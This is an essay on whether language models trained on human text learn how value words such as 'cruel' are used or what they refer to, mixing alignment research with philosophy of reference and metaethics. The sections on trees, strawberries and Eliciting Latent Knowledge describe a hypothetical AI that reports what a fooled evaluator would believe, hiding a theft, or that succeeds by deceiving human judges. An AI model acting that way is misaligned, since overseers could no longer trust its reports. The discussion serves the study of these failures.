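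His sequel, *Take 5*, raises the possibility that a model won't learn all of these abstractions. Once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training does little to encourage it. What the network learns may then depend on its starting point. Steiner distinguishes useful abstractions from vital ones, without which a system can't do certain tasks. He suspects that the vital ones are more like "discrete object" than "human values". A reply proposed an intermediate standard, under which natural abstractions are those that systems shaped by local selection, such as neural networks, tend to converge on.

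The existence of many abstractions is a smaller problem for value concepts than for a plan to find *the* human values. Some writers call a division fair because it is equal, and others because it follows the hours worked. A model that had learned only one of these notions would predict the other writers badly, so predictive training pushes it towards learning both. This push is weaker for notions that few writers use, and Steiner's point about laziness applies most to those.

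### One behaviour, opposite goals

The objections so far do not rule out that a good enough predictor contains people's values somewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that perfectly predicting what people do would not be enough to determine what they value.

In this model, a person's policy π gives her action in every situation. The policy comes from a reward function R, which scores actions by how well they serve her goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer who knows π completely still has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, where p(R) = π.

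Suppose a woman passes a dog tied up without water and gives it some. If R scores giving water as 1 and walking on as 0, a perfect maximiser of R would give the water. So would a perfect minimiser of −R, which scores giving water as −1 and walking on as 0. The same holds in every situation, because the action that maximises R always minimises −R. The woman can therefore be described as wanting the dog to drink and being perfectly rational, or as wanting it to go thirsty and always choosing the worst action for that goal. No observation of her in any situation can distinguish these two descriptions. A third description, in which she has no goals at all, also fits.

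Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so a sensible account of the woman and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The accounts that treat her as a perfect maximiser, a perfect minimiser or a woman without goals are all close to the simplest possible.

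They argue, without proving it, that the account we would recognise as correct for a real person is more complex than these, because it would have to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't favour that account either.

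The choice makes a large difference when a machine acts on it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, calls preferences "prediction-identical" if they lead to the same predictions about behaviour. A commenter there gave the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. An AI might conclude that he would rather not, and help him cut down. By similar reasoning, an AI might conclude that he really wants heroin and is mistaken not to try it, since he would act as if he wanted it once he had tried it.

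People nevertheless work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong later accepted this as a fair criticism when it comes to people judging other people. He thinks they have similar mental machinery for reading one another, so they share assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. He expected those assumptions to work in typical situations and fail in strange ones, such as a world transformed by powerful AI.

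One reader thought the proof showed too much, because changing a few words would turn it into a proof that computers have no files. A simulation of every particle in a computer would include no concept of files, but files are useful for predicting approximately what the computer will do, and the reader thought the same was true of values. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports Armstrong. The reader admitted that one first has to say roughly what a file is, for instance what you see when you click on the file viewer, and that definition is the sort of added assumption Armstrong says is necessary.

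Examining the algorithm a person uses to decide may also help. In an example in the appendix to the original paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but one algorithm uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read her algorithm could therefore tell which motive she had, if its labels meant what they appeared to mean.

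In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong says that simplicity is quite effective for getting from behaviour to a mechanism that could produce it, but doesn't determine which part of the mechanism to label "beliefs" and which part "preferences". That requires further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. He allows that a few such assumptions might be enough. When a commenter argues that an AI would find preferences as useful for describing a hockey game as people do, he answers that it might, and that the matter is worth investigating empirically.

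The result also assumes that each person has a single reward function for an observer to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that some values cannot be measured on one scale and that people construct many of their preferences as they go. If so, inferring someone's values is even harder.

This problem affects value concepts less than it affects values. Under R the woman wants to relieve the dog's thirst and under −R she wants it to continue, but both separate giving the dog water from walking past it. The description without goals puts that distinction in the planner, which still has to produce the first action and not the second. She would also call the dog's owner cruel but not the vet, so any description that predicts what she says must distinguish the two somehow, whether it attributes kindness or malice to her. The observer still cannot tell which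 side of the distinction she favours.

The result is a bigger problem for the referent reading. In the town where people call it cruel to beat a horse but not a servant, an observer can say that the townspeople use "cruel" for indifference to pain and are mistaken about servants. She can also say that they use it for indifference to animals' pain and are not mistaken. Both descriptions fit everything the townspeople say. To choose between them, she has to separate what the word refers to from errors in applying it, which is much like separating a person's goals from her errors in pursuing them.

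## The case that a model learns how a value word is used and not what it refers to

A system that only has to predict what the townspeople say about horses and servants doesn't need to separate their mistakes from their meaning. People who favour the usage reading can therefore accept most of the causal argument, including that a model will represent a human concept, perhaps in much the form people have it. But they think the model represents how people judge, mistakes included, and not what people are trying to judge.

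### Trees and what people call trees

The alignment researcher Leo Gao made this argument about trees in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post he described as written fast and probably partly confused. A woman who looks at things and decides whether each is a tree must be following some procedure that takes in what she sees and returns "tree" or "not tree". If she does this often, representing the procedure's output will help a system predict her behaviour. But a good enough fake would fool her, perhaps because she doesn't know much biology. She would call it a tree and recommend the spot to a friend for a picnic, so a system that predicts her well has to reproduce her mistake.

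She is also, in some sense, trying to refer to actual trees. Gao considers defining an actual tree as whatever she would call a tree after improving her understanding in all the ways she would endorse, such as studying a biology textbook. But this process might never settle, might settle on something other than actual trees, or might take far too long, so the concept may not be well defined. Even if it is, he thinks it is much less useful for predicting her behavior than the procedure she actually follows, because her behavior depends on what she currently believes.

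Gao had once hoped that language models would come to understand human values by learning from a great deal of human writing, and that engineers would then only have to direct an AI at that understanding. He came to think that the model would instead contain the procedure people use to judge outcomes, and that an AI directed at that procedure could succeed by fooling people. Asking the model in plain English for "the actual thing" doesn't help, because the model has to interpret those words too.

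In the comments, a reader suggested that a model of the ordinary procedure might be good enough if nobody optimised very hard against it. Gao found this plausible but said he was thinking of systems far more capable than people. Another reader expected that a model trained on live human feedback would have to learn how human concepts correspond to the world. Gao replied that the person giving the feedback could still be fooled, for instance if someone cut down a tree and replaced it with a papier-mâché one.

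### Where labels come from

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* adds a reason why a learner might learn the fallible procedure instead of the thing itself. In its example, an AI has to learn what it is for a strawberry to be on a pedestal. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees what looks to her like a strawberry. Her presses are the labels. Each comes at the end of a causal chain in which a strawberry grows on a farm, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, classifies it and pushes the button. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but "comes from a strawberry farm" and "makes her think of a strawberry" would sort the examples in much the same way.

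Concepts further down the chain fit the labels better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A rule about what pushes the button explains that label, but no fact about strawberries does. The same rule covers the ordinary cases, because strawberries normally cause her to press. Experiments don't help either, because if the AI tests its idea of the concept with a plastic strawberry that fools her, she still presses the button.

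For a value word, the chain might begin with how a schoolmaster treats a boy. A parent hears about it, judges it cruel, and writes to a newspaper, where an editor changes "inhumane" to "cruel" to shorten the headline. Predictive training scores the model only on the last link, the printed word. As Gao notes, one language model's vocabulary contains four separate items for "tree" that differ only in capitals and spacing, so the model has to learn a good deal about typing that is unrelated to trees or to what people think of them.

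Taken strictly, this argument would also count against the parent's judgement, because the editor comes after the parent, so the argument seems too strong. A system that predicts button presses very well would probably represent the strawberry, the woman's eyesight and the banana peel separately, since each affects whether the button is pressed. The strawberry case is a problem mainly for a learner that has to match the label to a single concept. Arbital treats the problem as possibly solvable, for example by making the AI keep everything it infers about the second person in one part of its model, so that none of it becomes part of the concept "strawberry".

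### Smiles and "good"

Yudkowsky had made a related argument about value terms in *Magical Categories*, in answer to Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines should then have this recognition built in as their basic values. Yudkowsky said such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and would not make a mistake that any person could avoid.

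Yudkowsky answered that the training data do not make it a mistake. Suppose people label three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative, and the AI trains on these examples. It later encounters a smiley face made of molecules. A rule that counts this as a smile and a rule that doesn't both fit every label. As with the pictures of dogs, there are so many ways to sort images into two groups that a vast number of rules fit any realistic number of labels. Which rule the AI adopts depends on how it generalises.

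Yudkowsky thinks people reject the molecular smiley face at once because they know what they want the AI to do. They use their values to draw the boundary, and the training labels contain no information about values that didn't affect them. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because the Greeks had no life support and never had to consider the question. He concludes that no training data could fully define the boundaries of a category like "good".

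This argument is somewhat weaker for language models, because text is full of imaginary cases and people's reasons for their judgments, which labelled photographs lack. A model trained on enough of the web can even learn from Yudkowsky's essay that people don't want a galaxy of smiley faces. The counting argument still holds for cases that nobody has discussed, but it holds equally for every concept, including "what people would call good", so it doesn't support the usage reading over the referent reading. Learners who pick up "dog" from five examples have the same problem and mostly succeed.

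### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the most general statement of the problem. It describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, and one part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or interfere with the camera, so that the picture looked fine after the diamond had gone. A predictor that correctly forecasts such a picture seems in some sense to know about the theft. To extract that knowledge, the researchers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. People supply the correct answers for training in cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened.

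Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When a theft leaves the video looking normal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who supply the answers ever make mistakes, the human simulator gets the better score because it copies those mistakes.

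Christiano and colleagues consider getting better answers by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then say what really happened. A reporter that simulates the fooled observers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a better observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, would match all the new answers and still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands. Ordinary text contains something like the operator's answers, in confessions and private diaries. A model trained on them can't rely on simulating the neighbours' first impressions, but it could simulate an unusually well-informed neighbour.

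Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why training may not favour the direct translator for being simpler than the human simulator. The direct translator needs only a way to convert the predictor's terms into ours, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the conversion becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. A predictor may also need a good model of people to make its predictions, and the reporter could reuse that model. This applies especially to a language model, since most of what it predicts is human behaviour.

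"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a diamond as its example because nobody disputes what it means for a diamond to be in a room, and it leaves out questions about how good an outcome is. Comparing this case with "cruel" therefore assumes that there are facts about cruelty for a direct translator to report, and some philosophers deny that there are.

### A thousand acts

Suppose the assumption holds and people carry out 1,000 acts, 500 of them cruel. They conceal 50 of the cruel acts well enough that observers approve of them. The observers judge the other 950 acts correctly and always say what they think.

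| | Observers call it cruel | Observers approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 450 | 50 |
| Not cruel | 0 | 500 |

A model of the observers' judgement predicts their words in all 1,000 cases. A model of cruelty itself predicts that they will say "cruel" 500 times and is wrong about the 50 concealed acts. Knowing the observers' judgement removes the average of 0.23 bits of uncertainty about their words that remains when we know only whether each act was cruel.

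Let C be whether an act is cruel, J the observers' judgement and W their words. Then P(W | J, C) = P(W | J), so once a model represents the judgement, adding the cruelty does not improve its predictions of their words. Given the judgement, the words also carry no further information about the cruelty. Of the 550 acts the observers approve of, 50 are cruel, so an approved act has about a 9% chance of being cruel, whatever else they say about it. A learner that has only their words therefore gains nothing by representing C and cannot identify the 50 cruel acts.

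Errors in this example are common, at 1 in 20. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if training could find the direct translator from 10,000 examples, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They suggest several ways to reduce errors, such as discarding answers that people are not confident about, but nobody checks ordinary text this way.

### Traces that bypass the first judgement

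The best reply is that the data include more than observers' first words. Cruel treatment also causes injuries, which a doctor may record. A victim may testify years later, a colleague may confess, and the observers may take back what they said. The injuries and the victim's memories come from the act itself, whatever the observers thought of it at the time.

Suppose that a medical record of injury follows 60% of cruel acts and 2% of the others, whether or not anyone concealed them, and that later testimony follows at the same rates, independently of the record once we know whether the act was cruel. Of the 550 acts that observers approved, 30 cruel ones and 10 others will have a medical record. A predictor given only the observers' judgement should put the chance of later testimony at 7%. If it is also given a medical record, the chance that the act was cruel rises from 9% to 75%, and the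 chance of later testimony rises to about 45%. As with the tenant's reactions to her rent, a predictor can save effort by representing the hidden cause, which here is whether the act was cruel. It still needs the observers' judgement to predict what they said at the time, so representing both helps it predict a broad enough archive.

Gao allows for this, and much of his remaining optimism rests on the possibility that the concept "actually a tree" is useful for a model's own best account of the world, or easy to derive from it. The concept could help a model predict, for example, that a real tree will come into leaf in spring and that a papier-mâché one will go soft in the rain. But he expects a model's way of dividing the world to move further from ours as it becomes more capable, which would make the concept harder to derive.

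A model that represents both has to distinguish the facts from what people believe about them. Some evidence suggests that language models can do this. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, and some responded to what a character in a story knew, though less than people do.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries to turn such traces into a method for pointing at a thing rather than its appearance. Its example is the glider, a shape that moves diagonally across the grid of cells that Dennett used. Scientists who cannot see the grid have two sensors that each fire 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, one would fire exactly 100 steps after the other 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that something travels between the sensors.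 They train a model to predict the readings, then look inside it for whatever explains the correlation. A new pair of readings counts as a glider only if the same explanation covers it.

Applied to strawberries, the method starts from the fact that a certain shape, colour, smell and taste usually occur together. A laboratory imitation made to match all four is not a strawberry, because they occur together for a different reason. The method works only if the tests are strict enough that very few fakes passed them in the training data. It also tends to reject real gliders that arise in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, so that a glider's origin would not matter, but it is not sure the idea will work. A similar method for "cruel" might reject cruelty inflicted by a new means, such as an app, and people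 would particularly want to rely on the method in such cases.

The traces reply fails if every cruel act that observers missed also left no other evidence, because the data would then give a model no reason to represent cruelty apart from the judgement of it. But real concealment varies, and a model that learned the distinction from partly hidden cases could apply it to completely hidden ones. A bigger problem is that the common cause of the traces may not be cruelty. Surgery also leaves scars, and patients remember the pain. A model could predict most of the medical records and testimony from "severe pain" alone, and would need evidence about motives to distinguish the surgeon from the tormentor.

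Retractions are also less independent of people's judgments than injuries are. A neighbour who says twenty years later that the school was cruel after all is judging it again with more information. A model can predict this by representing what people say once they know more, as the simulator of a better observer does. The reply also deals only with ignorance of the facts. The townspeople who beat their servants already see the bruises and hear the complaints. Those traces would lead a model to represent the servants' pain, but nothing in the town's writings connects that pain with the word "cruel".

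### Which one the word picks out

Suppose the data are broad enough that a model represents both cruelty and people's judgements of it. The two agree on 950 of the 1,000 acts, and where they disagree, the observers' use of "cruel" follows the judgement. Predictive training can still reward the model for connecting the word with either one, depending on who is speaking. If a novelist describes a cruelty that none of the characters suspects, the model would predict the narrator's use of "cruel" better from the fact that the act was cruel, and a character's use better from that character's opinion. Predictive training does not by itself determine which of the two the model's answer will express when a user asks whether something was cruel.

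Further training on human feedback may not settle it either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about an AI that answers questions about things its evaluator cannot observe. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the AI can learn their pattern, then every AI that performs optimally in all circumstances will report what the evaluator would think rather than what the AI itself believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an AI, provided that training doesn't favor any AI over others that perform equally well.

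Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables. Their results therefore apply even to an AI that represents the fact in our own terms, which is the most that the traces reply could establish. But the second result shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. The results also don't rule out methods that look inside the AI instead of judging it by its answers.

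Gao reports Collin Burns's argument that a fairly short specification could, in principle, distinguish the truth from human opinion inside a model. The specification would be a list of correct answers to questions that people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Only a representation of the truth would match the whole list. Gao replies that a short specification can involve an enormous amount of computation, so training might still not find what it describes.

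For "cruel", the obvious equivalent would be a list of the 50 concealed acts, made after the acts were discovered. This list would separate cruelty from the observers' first judgement, but not from what well-informed people call cruel, because well-informed people made the list. Separating cruelty from their judgement would require a case that they get wrong, and a way of knowing they got it wrong that does not rely on their judgement.

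## What a value word refers to, and whether use is enough to fix it

Anyone who says that well-informed people could be wrong about cruelty assumes that "cruel" has a referent and that people's use of the word can fail to match it. Gao could assume this about trees without much argument. Philosophers disagree about whether it is true of value words, partly because they disagree about how any word gets its meaning. On some theories, a model that has fully mastered the use of "cruel" has nothing more to learn about what it means. On others, the model's word may refer to cruelty even if the model is very bad at telling what is cruel.

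### Use that includes correction

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that, for most purposes, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Inferential-role semantics similarly holds that a word gets its meaning from the inferences people make to it and from it. Someone who understands "cruel" will infer that a man was cruel if he starved his dog to see what it would do, and will infer from his cruelty that he shouldn't have another dog. On this view, she does not also have to attach the word to an object called cruelty.

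The best argument for theories of this kind is that people understand many words without being able to say what they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, or keep track of them entirely online. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so the stamps themselves can't determine the concept. The concept depends on the stamp's role, which is that you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards arrived, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. People also argue perfectly well about justice, even though the word "justice" has no discernible object.

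If this is right, text is better evidence of meaning than it looks. People's concepts produced the text, much as gravity produced the movements of the moon, and Piantadosi and Hill think that a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text. They don't claim that training guarantees this. In their view, only the relations among a model's internal states could show whether it has a concept, and reference is an optional part of a concept's role. They also thought that the models of 2022 lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's choice of words. That gap seems more serious for "cruel" than for "stamp".

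In these theories, the "use" of "cruel" includes how people justify calling something cruel, challenge each other's verdicts and take back their own, as well as who said the word and when. Suppose a newcomer asks the townspeople why it is cruel to beat a horse. They say that the horse feels the whip and has done nothing to deserve it. She points out that the same is true of the servant. If this embarrasses them, and some of them change their minds, then their own practice contains a standard by which they were mistaken. A model that learned the whole practice would learn that standard too, and the usage reading and the referent reading would differ much less than they seemed to.

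It is harder to say which changes of mind are corrections. A demagogue might persuade the same town that horses deserve to be whipped as well. A use theorist can answer that people also have habits of criticising bad arguments, but those habits can fail too. If the townspeople heard every argument on behalf of the servants and were persuaded by none of them, a pure use theorist would have trouble finding any mistake in what they say, because they would be following their own standard perfectly, even if the newcomer could call them wrong by hers.

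### The octopus and the coconut

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts. In their example, as Piantadosi and Hill retell it, an octopus eavesdrops on two people who live on land and learns to use their words correctly. If it had to find a coconut, it would fail, because it knows which words go with "coconut" but not what "coconut" or any of those words refers to.

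A text predictor seems better placed to pick out a cruel act than the octopus is to pick out a coconut, because people often judge acts they know only from a description. A juror who reads that a man locked his mother out in the snow can judge him without having seen it. Bender and Koller could reply that "locked", "mother" and "snow" have no more meaning for the model than "coconut" has for the octopus, but that objection applies to the model's whole vocabulary, not to value words in particular. Training on images as well as text would help a model identify coconuts but would probably help it less with cruelty, since a photograph of a man cutting into someone doesn't show whether he means to heal or to hurt.

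*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Reference through a community

Hilary Putnam argued that what speakers believe does not settle what their words refer to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that people on each planet had been calling "water".

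Putnam also pointed out that many speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "that's a beech", she says something false, so her word must already refer to beeches. She relies on other people who know about trees.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition, called externalism, to language models. Their character Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes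 back to Peano. A language model also gets its words from that community, so they argue that its isolation from the world is no special obstacle to reference, though they leave open whether a model counts as a member. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had defended a similar conclusion in 2021, but thought that the standard externalist theories were too centred on human beings to apply to AI unchanged.

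Others think that Luke, unlike a model, intends to talk about Peano. He knows almost nothing about Peano, but *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that a speaker can intend to talk about a thing without knowing anything about its nature. Examples like Luke's therefore don't show that reference needs no intention. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that it may need a slight one, to use the word for whatever the community uses it for. They warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things long before she can explain what a speech community is. They leave open whether models have even this much intention.

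### Inheriting a referent and tracking it

Even if externalists are right that "cruel" in a model's output refers to cruelty, the model may still be unable to identify cruelty. If the woman who can't tell elms from beeches went to a nursery with ten of each and tried to choose ten beeches, she would come back with about five beeches. Her word would still refer to beeches, because she inherited its referent from her community, but she can't pick them out.

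Mandelkern and Linzen note that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. Bender and Koller mainly claim that training on text is not enough for a model to *learn* how words connect with things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words *have* that connection, so they could both be right.

A model's "cruel" could therefore refer to cruelty even if everything inside the model followed the observers' opinion. If asked about the 50 cruel acts that their perpetrators had concealed, such a model would answer that they weren't cruel. Inherited reference makes that answer a false claim about cruelty, but doesn't prevent the mistake. The referent reading requires more than inherited reference, since it is a claim about what the model represents.

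It is also less clear how a community would supply the referent of a value word. Speakers who know little about beeches can defer to botanists. The newcomer and the townspeople have no such experts on cruelty, and each side might reject a priest or judge the other trusted. A language model also learns from the writings of many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that this could leave the reference of its words quite indeterminate, and add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. The indeterminacy matters little for "beech" but could matter a lot for "cruel", because the communities that use the word differently may be the ones whose dispute a user wants the model to help with.

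### The property that regulates the use of "good"

Richard Boyd's theory of "good" gives an account of what a value word might refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains it by comparison with health. Health is a complicated condition of the body that people can't see directly, so they infer it from causes such as food and disease and from its usual effects, such as energy and a long life. Boyd thinks goodness is a natural property of the same kind, a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, and that tend to support one another. In his view, "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster causally regulates how people use the word.

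This theory favours the referent reading more than any other in this area. If the cluster regulates how people use the word, it is one of the causes of what they write, and representing it may make prediction easier, as representing the tenant's judgement about her rent may. People can also be wrong about the cluster, since it can regulate their use of the word even if they sometimes misapply it. But the predictor might represent only a nearer cause, people's current opinions about what is good, and nothing that causes those opinions.

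Peter Railton, who belongs to the same school, says that what is good for a person is what he would choose if he were fully informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels terrible but doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would choose clear fluids, so they are good for him whatever he thinks. Don Loeb objected that we have no idea what a person who knew everything would want. A model trained on text has the same problem, because nobody who wrote the text knew everything. It can still work out what is good for Lonnie, because he is missing only one fact and plenty of people have written about dehydration.

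### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a version of Putnam's Twin Earth to attack Boyd's theory. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, but different properties regulate their use of the words. Elliott and Isserow (2024) tell the story with two characters in *Moral Kombat*. Sonya comes from Earth, where morality is mainly about consequences, and Kano comes from a world where it is more about duty. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says it isn't.

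Sonya and Kano seem to be having a real disagreement. If whatever regulates the use of a word fixed its referent, they would be talking about different properties and could both be right, like an Earthling and a Twin Earthling arguing over whether a glass contains "water". Horgan and Timmons conclude that the two speakers mean the same thing by "obligatory", and therefore that the properties regulating their use of the word can't determine what they mean by it.

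The intuition depends on how similar the two practices are. Elliott and Isserow imagine outworlders who call an action "right" only if it involves a lot of cardiovascular exercise, and who say that regularly performing "obligatory" actions leads to fat loss. We would be much more inclined to think these people were talking about fitness.

*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) gives a case that needs only one speaker. You are recovering from a spaceship crash and feel sure it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save several others, as in the trolley problem. A nurse says the forensics team has traced you to a planet where total happiness regulates the use of moral words, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. It would be very odd to decide on these grounds that pushing him is right after all.

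Naturalists have several replies. Elliott and Isserow deny that disagreement requires shared meanings. In their view it depends on the attitudes of the people arguing, so Sonya and Kano can disagree about charity even if "obligatory" refers to a different property when each of them uses it. They defend a theory on which a moral word refers to whatever best fills its role in ordinary moral thinking, but they say other naturalists could borrow parts of the reply. On this theory, ordinary moral thinking can be wrong about particular cases, just as ordinary thinking about physics confuses weight with mass. A language model might learn the role very well from text, including platitudes such as "people should discourage wrong actions". Working out which property best fills the role would be a separate task, and predicting the next word doesn't obviously require it.

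Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the objection does not apply to Boyd's theory, because the theory also puts an epistemic condition on reference. Roughly, a word refers to a property only if the property influences people's use of the word in a way that tends, over time, to make what they say with it more nearly true of that property.

### Properties that are easy to refer to

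Another reply is reference magnetism, an idea that philosophers usually trace to David Lewis. Some properties, called magnets, are easier to refer to than others, and a word can refer to one even when its speakers often misapply it. If obligation is a magnet, Sonya and Kano may both be referring to it, in which case at least one of them is wrong about charity.

Reference magnets may not be joints, though the two ideas are similar. Defenders of magnetism usually say that a property attracts reference because it is metaphysically fundamental, whereas a joint has to be useful for prediction, and a fundamental moral property might not be.

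Suppose people on Earth and people on the other world each judge 100 kinds of act. They agree on 80 and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other 20, and each group is right about 10 of those.

| What a model uses to predict verdicts | Right about Earth | Right about the other world |
|---|---|---|
| Each world's own standard | 100 | 100 |
| Obligation itself | 90 | 90 |

A model that has learned both standards gains nothing from representing obligation, as long as the verdicts stay the same. But if people in each world were slowly correcting their 10 mistakes, a model that represented obligation could predict which verdicts would change next, which it could not do from the two standards alone. So whether representing the referent helps a predictor depends largely on whether moral opinion tends to move towards it, which is close to the condition that Väyrynen finds in Boyd's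 theory. Even then, a shared trend would be ambiguous, because two societies can also come to agree through trade or conquest.

J. R. G. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains why "wrong" seems to keep its referent from one community to another without claiming that wrongness is especially fundamental. He relies on radical interpretation, the idea that a person's thoughts and words have whatever content best makes sense of her as a reasonable agent. The best interpretation depends partly on what is actually reasonable, so the explanation needs some moral assumptions of its own. A learner trying to find the referent this way would need them too. It could find moral assumptions in text, but they would be incompatible with one another, and predictive training would reward it for knowing who holds which.

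Knowing what a value word refers to may not settle how to act. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the facts about what is wrong and all the facts about what is wrong in the twins' sense. She still has to decide which set of facts to consult when she acts. Users of a model that represented both referents without error would face the same decision.

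### Views on which there is nothing to miss

All these theories assume that value words refer to something, which error theorists deny. They think that people who call an act wrong mean to describe a fact, but that there are no such facts. Richard Joyce, for instance, argues that a moral fact would have to give everybody a reason to act, whatever they wanted, and that natural facts don't do this. If all facts are natural, it follows that there are no moral facts. Naturalists reply that our concept of morality may not require such reasons. If error theorists are right, a model that represented only what people call wrong would leave out no facts about wrongness, and one that represented wrongness as a real property of acts would have learned a human mistake.

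Expressivists hold that calling an act cruel is mainly a way of expressing an attitude, and their main argument is about motivation. A person who says sincerely that she ought to give to charity, but has no inclination to give, seems not to mean it. If her judgement were just a belief about some natural fact, they argue, her indifference would be no more puzzling than indifference to the height of a hill. R. M. Hare said that such a person makes moral judgements only in "inverted commas", meaning that she reports what others call right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir think instead that people can make real moral judgements without caring about them.

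On an expressivist view, a model might fall short in what it cares about rather than in what it knows. An expressivist who hates the beating of servants will say that the townspeople were mistaken, and in saying so she expresses her own disapproval. A model could predict every word of this. But if nothing in it worked like disapproval, it would still use "cruel" only to report what others call cruel, and neither more information about cruelty nor better prediction would change that.

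Wentworth and Lorell take a middle position on a person's values in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television that shows a computer-generated object, a "squirgle". No squirgle exists in the world, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. She would struggle to predict the pictures without some concept of the squirgle. Harry Potter doesn't exist either, yet a reader who says that his eyes are brown is wrong, because the books consistently describe them as green.

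On this account, a person's values have no referent out in the world either. The reward signals her brain receives play the part of the screen. Her values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes those signals, and she can be wrong about what her values are. Someone might believe he wants power and then discover that he feels squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If he would have felt the same at any earlier time, his values haven't changed and he has only learned what they were. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this account depends on the empirical claim that reward signals compress well in this way. If they don't, a sceptic would be correct to say that people have nothing to be right or wrong about.

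One reader questioned whether reward signals can determine what someone values. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as interference, like a fault that turns half a television screen blue, but some people who take the drug say they like and value it. Another reader brought up rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it, and asked whether their values change or whether they valued a steady balance of salt all along. The reply in the thread was that the correct description is whichever one compresses the rewards better.

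The essay is about what people want, but its idea extends naturally to the word "cruel". Suppose many of the townspeople feel sick when they hear a servant being beaten, and explain the feeling away. A compact account of their reactions might then treat servants and horses alike, and the townspeople would be wrong about their own values. If they feel nothing, they are not making this mistake. A language model has less direct evidence than they do, since it only reads what people write about their reactions. It could find the pattern only if enough of the townspeople had admitted in writing to feeling sick.

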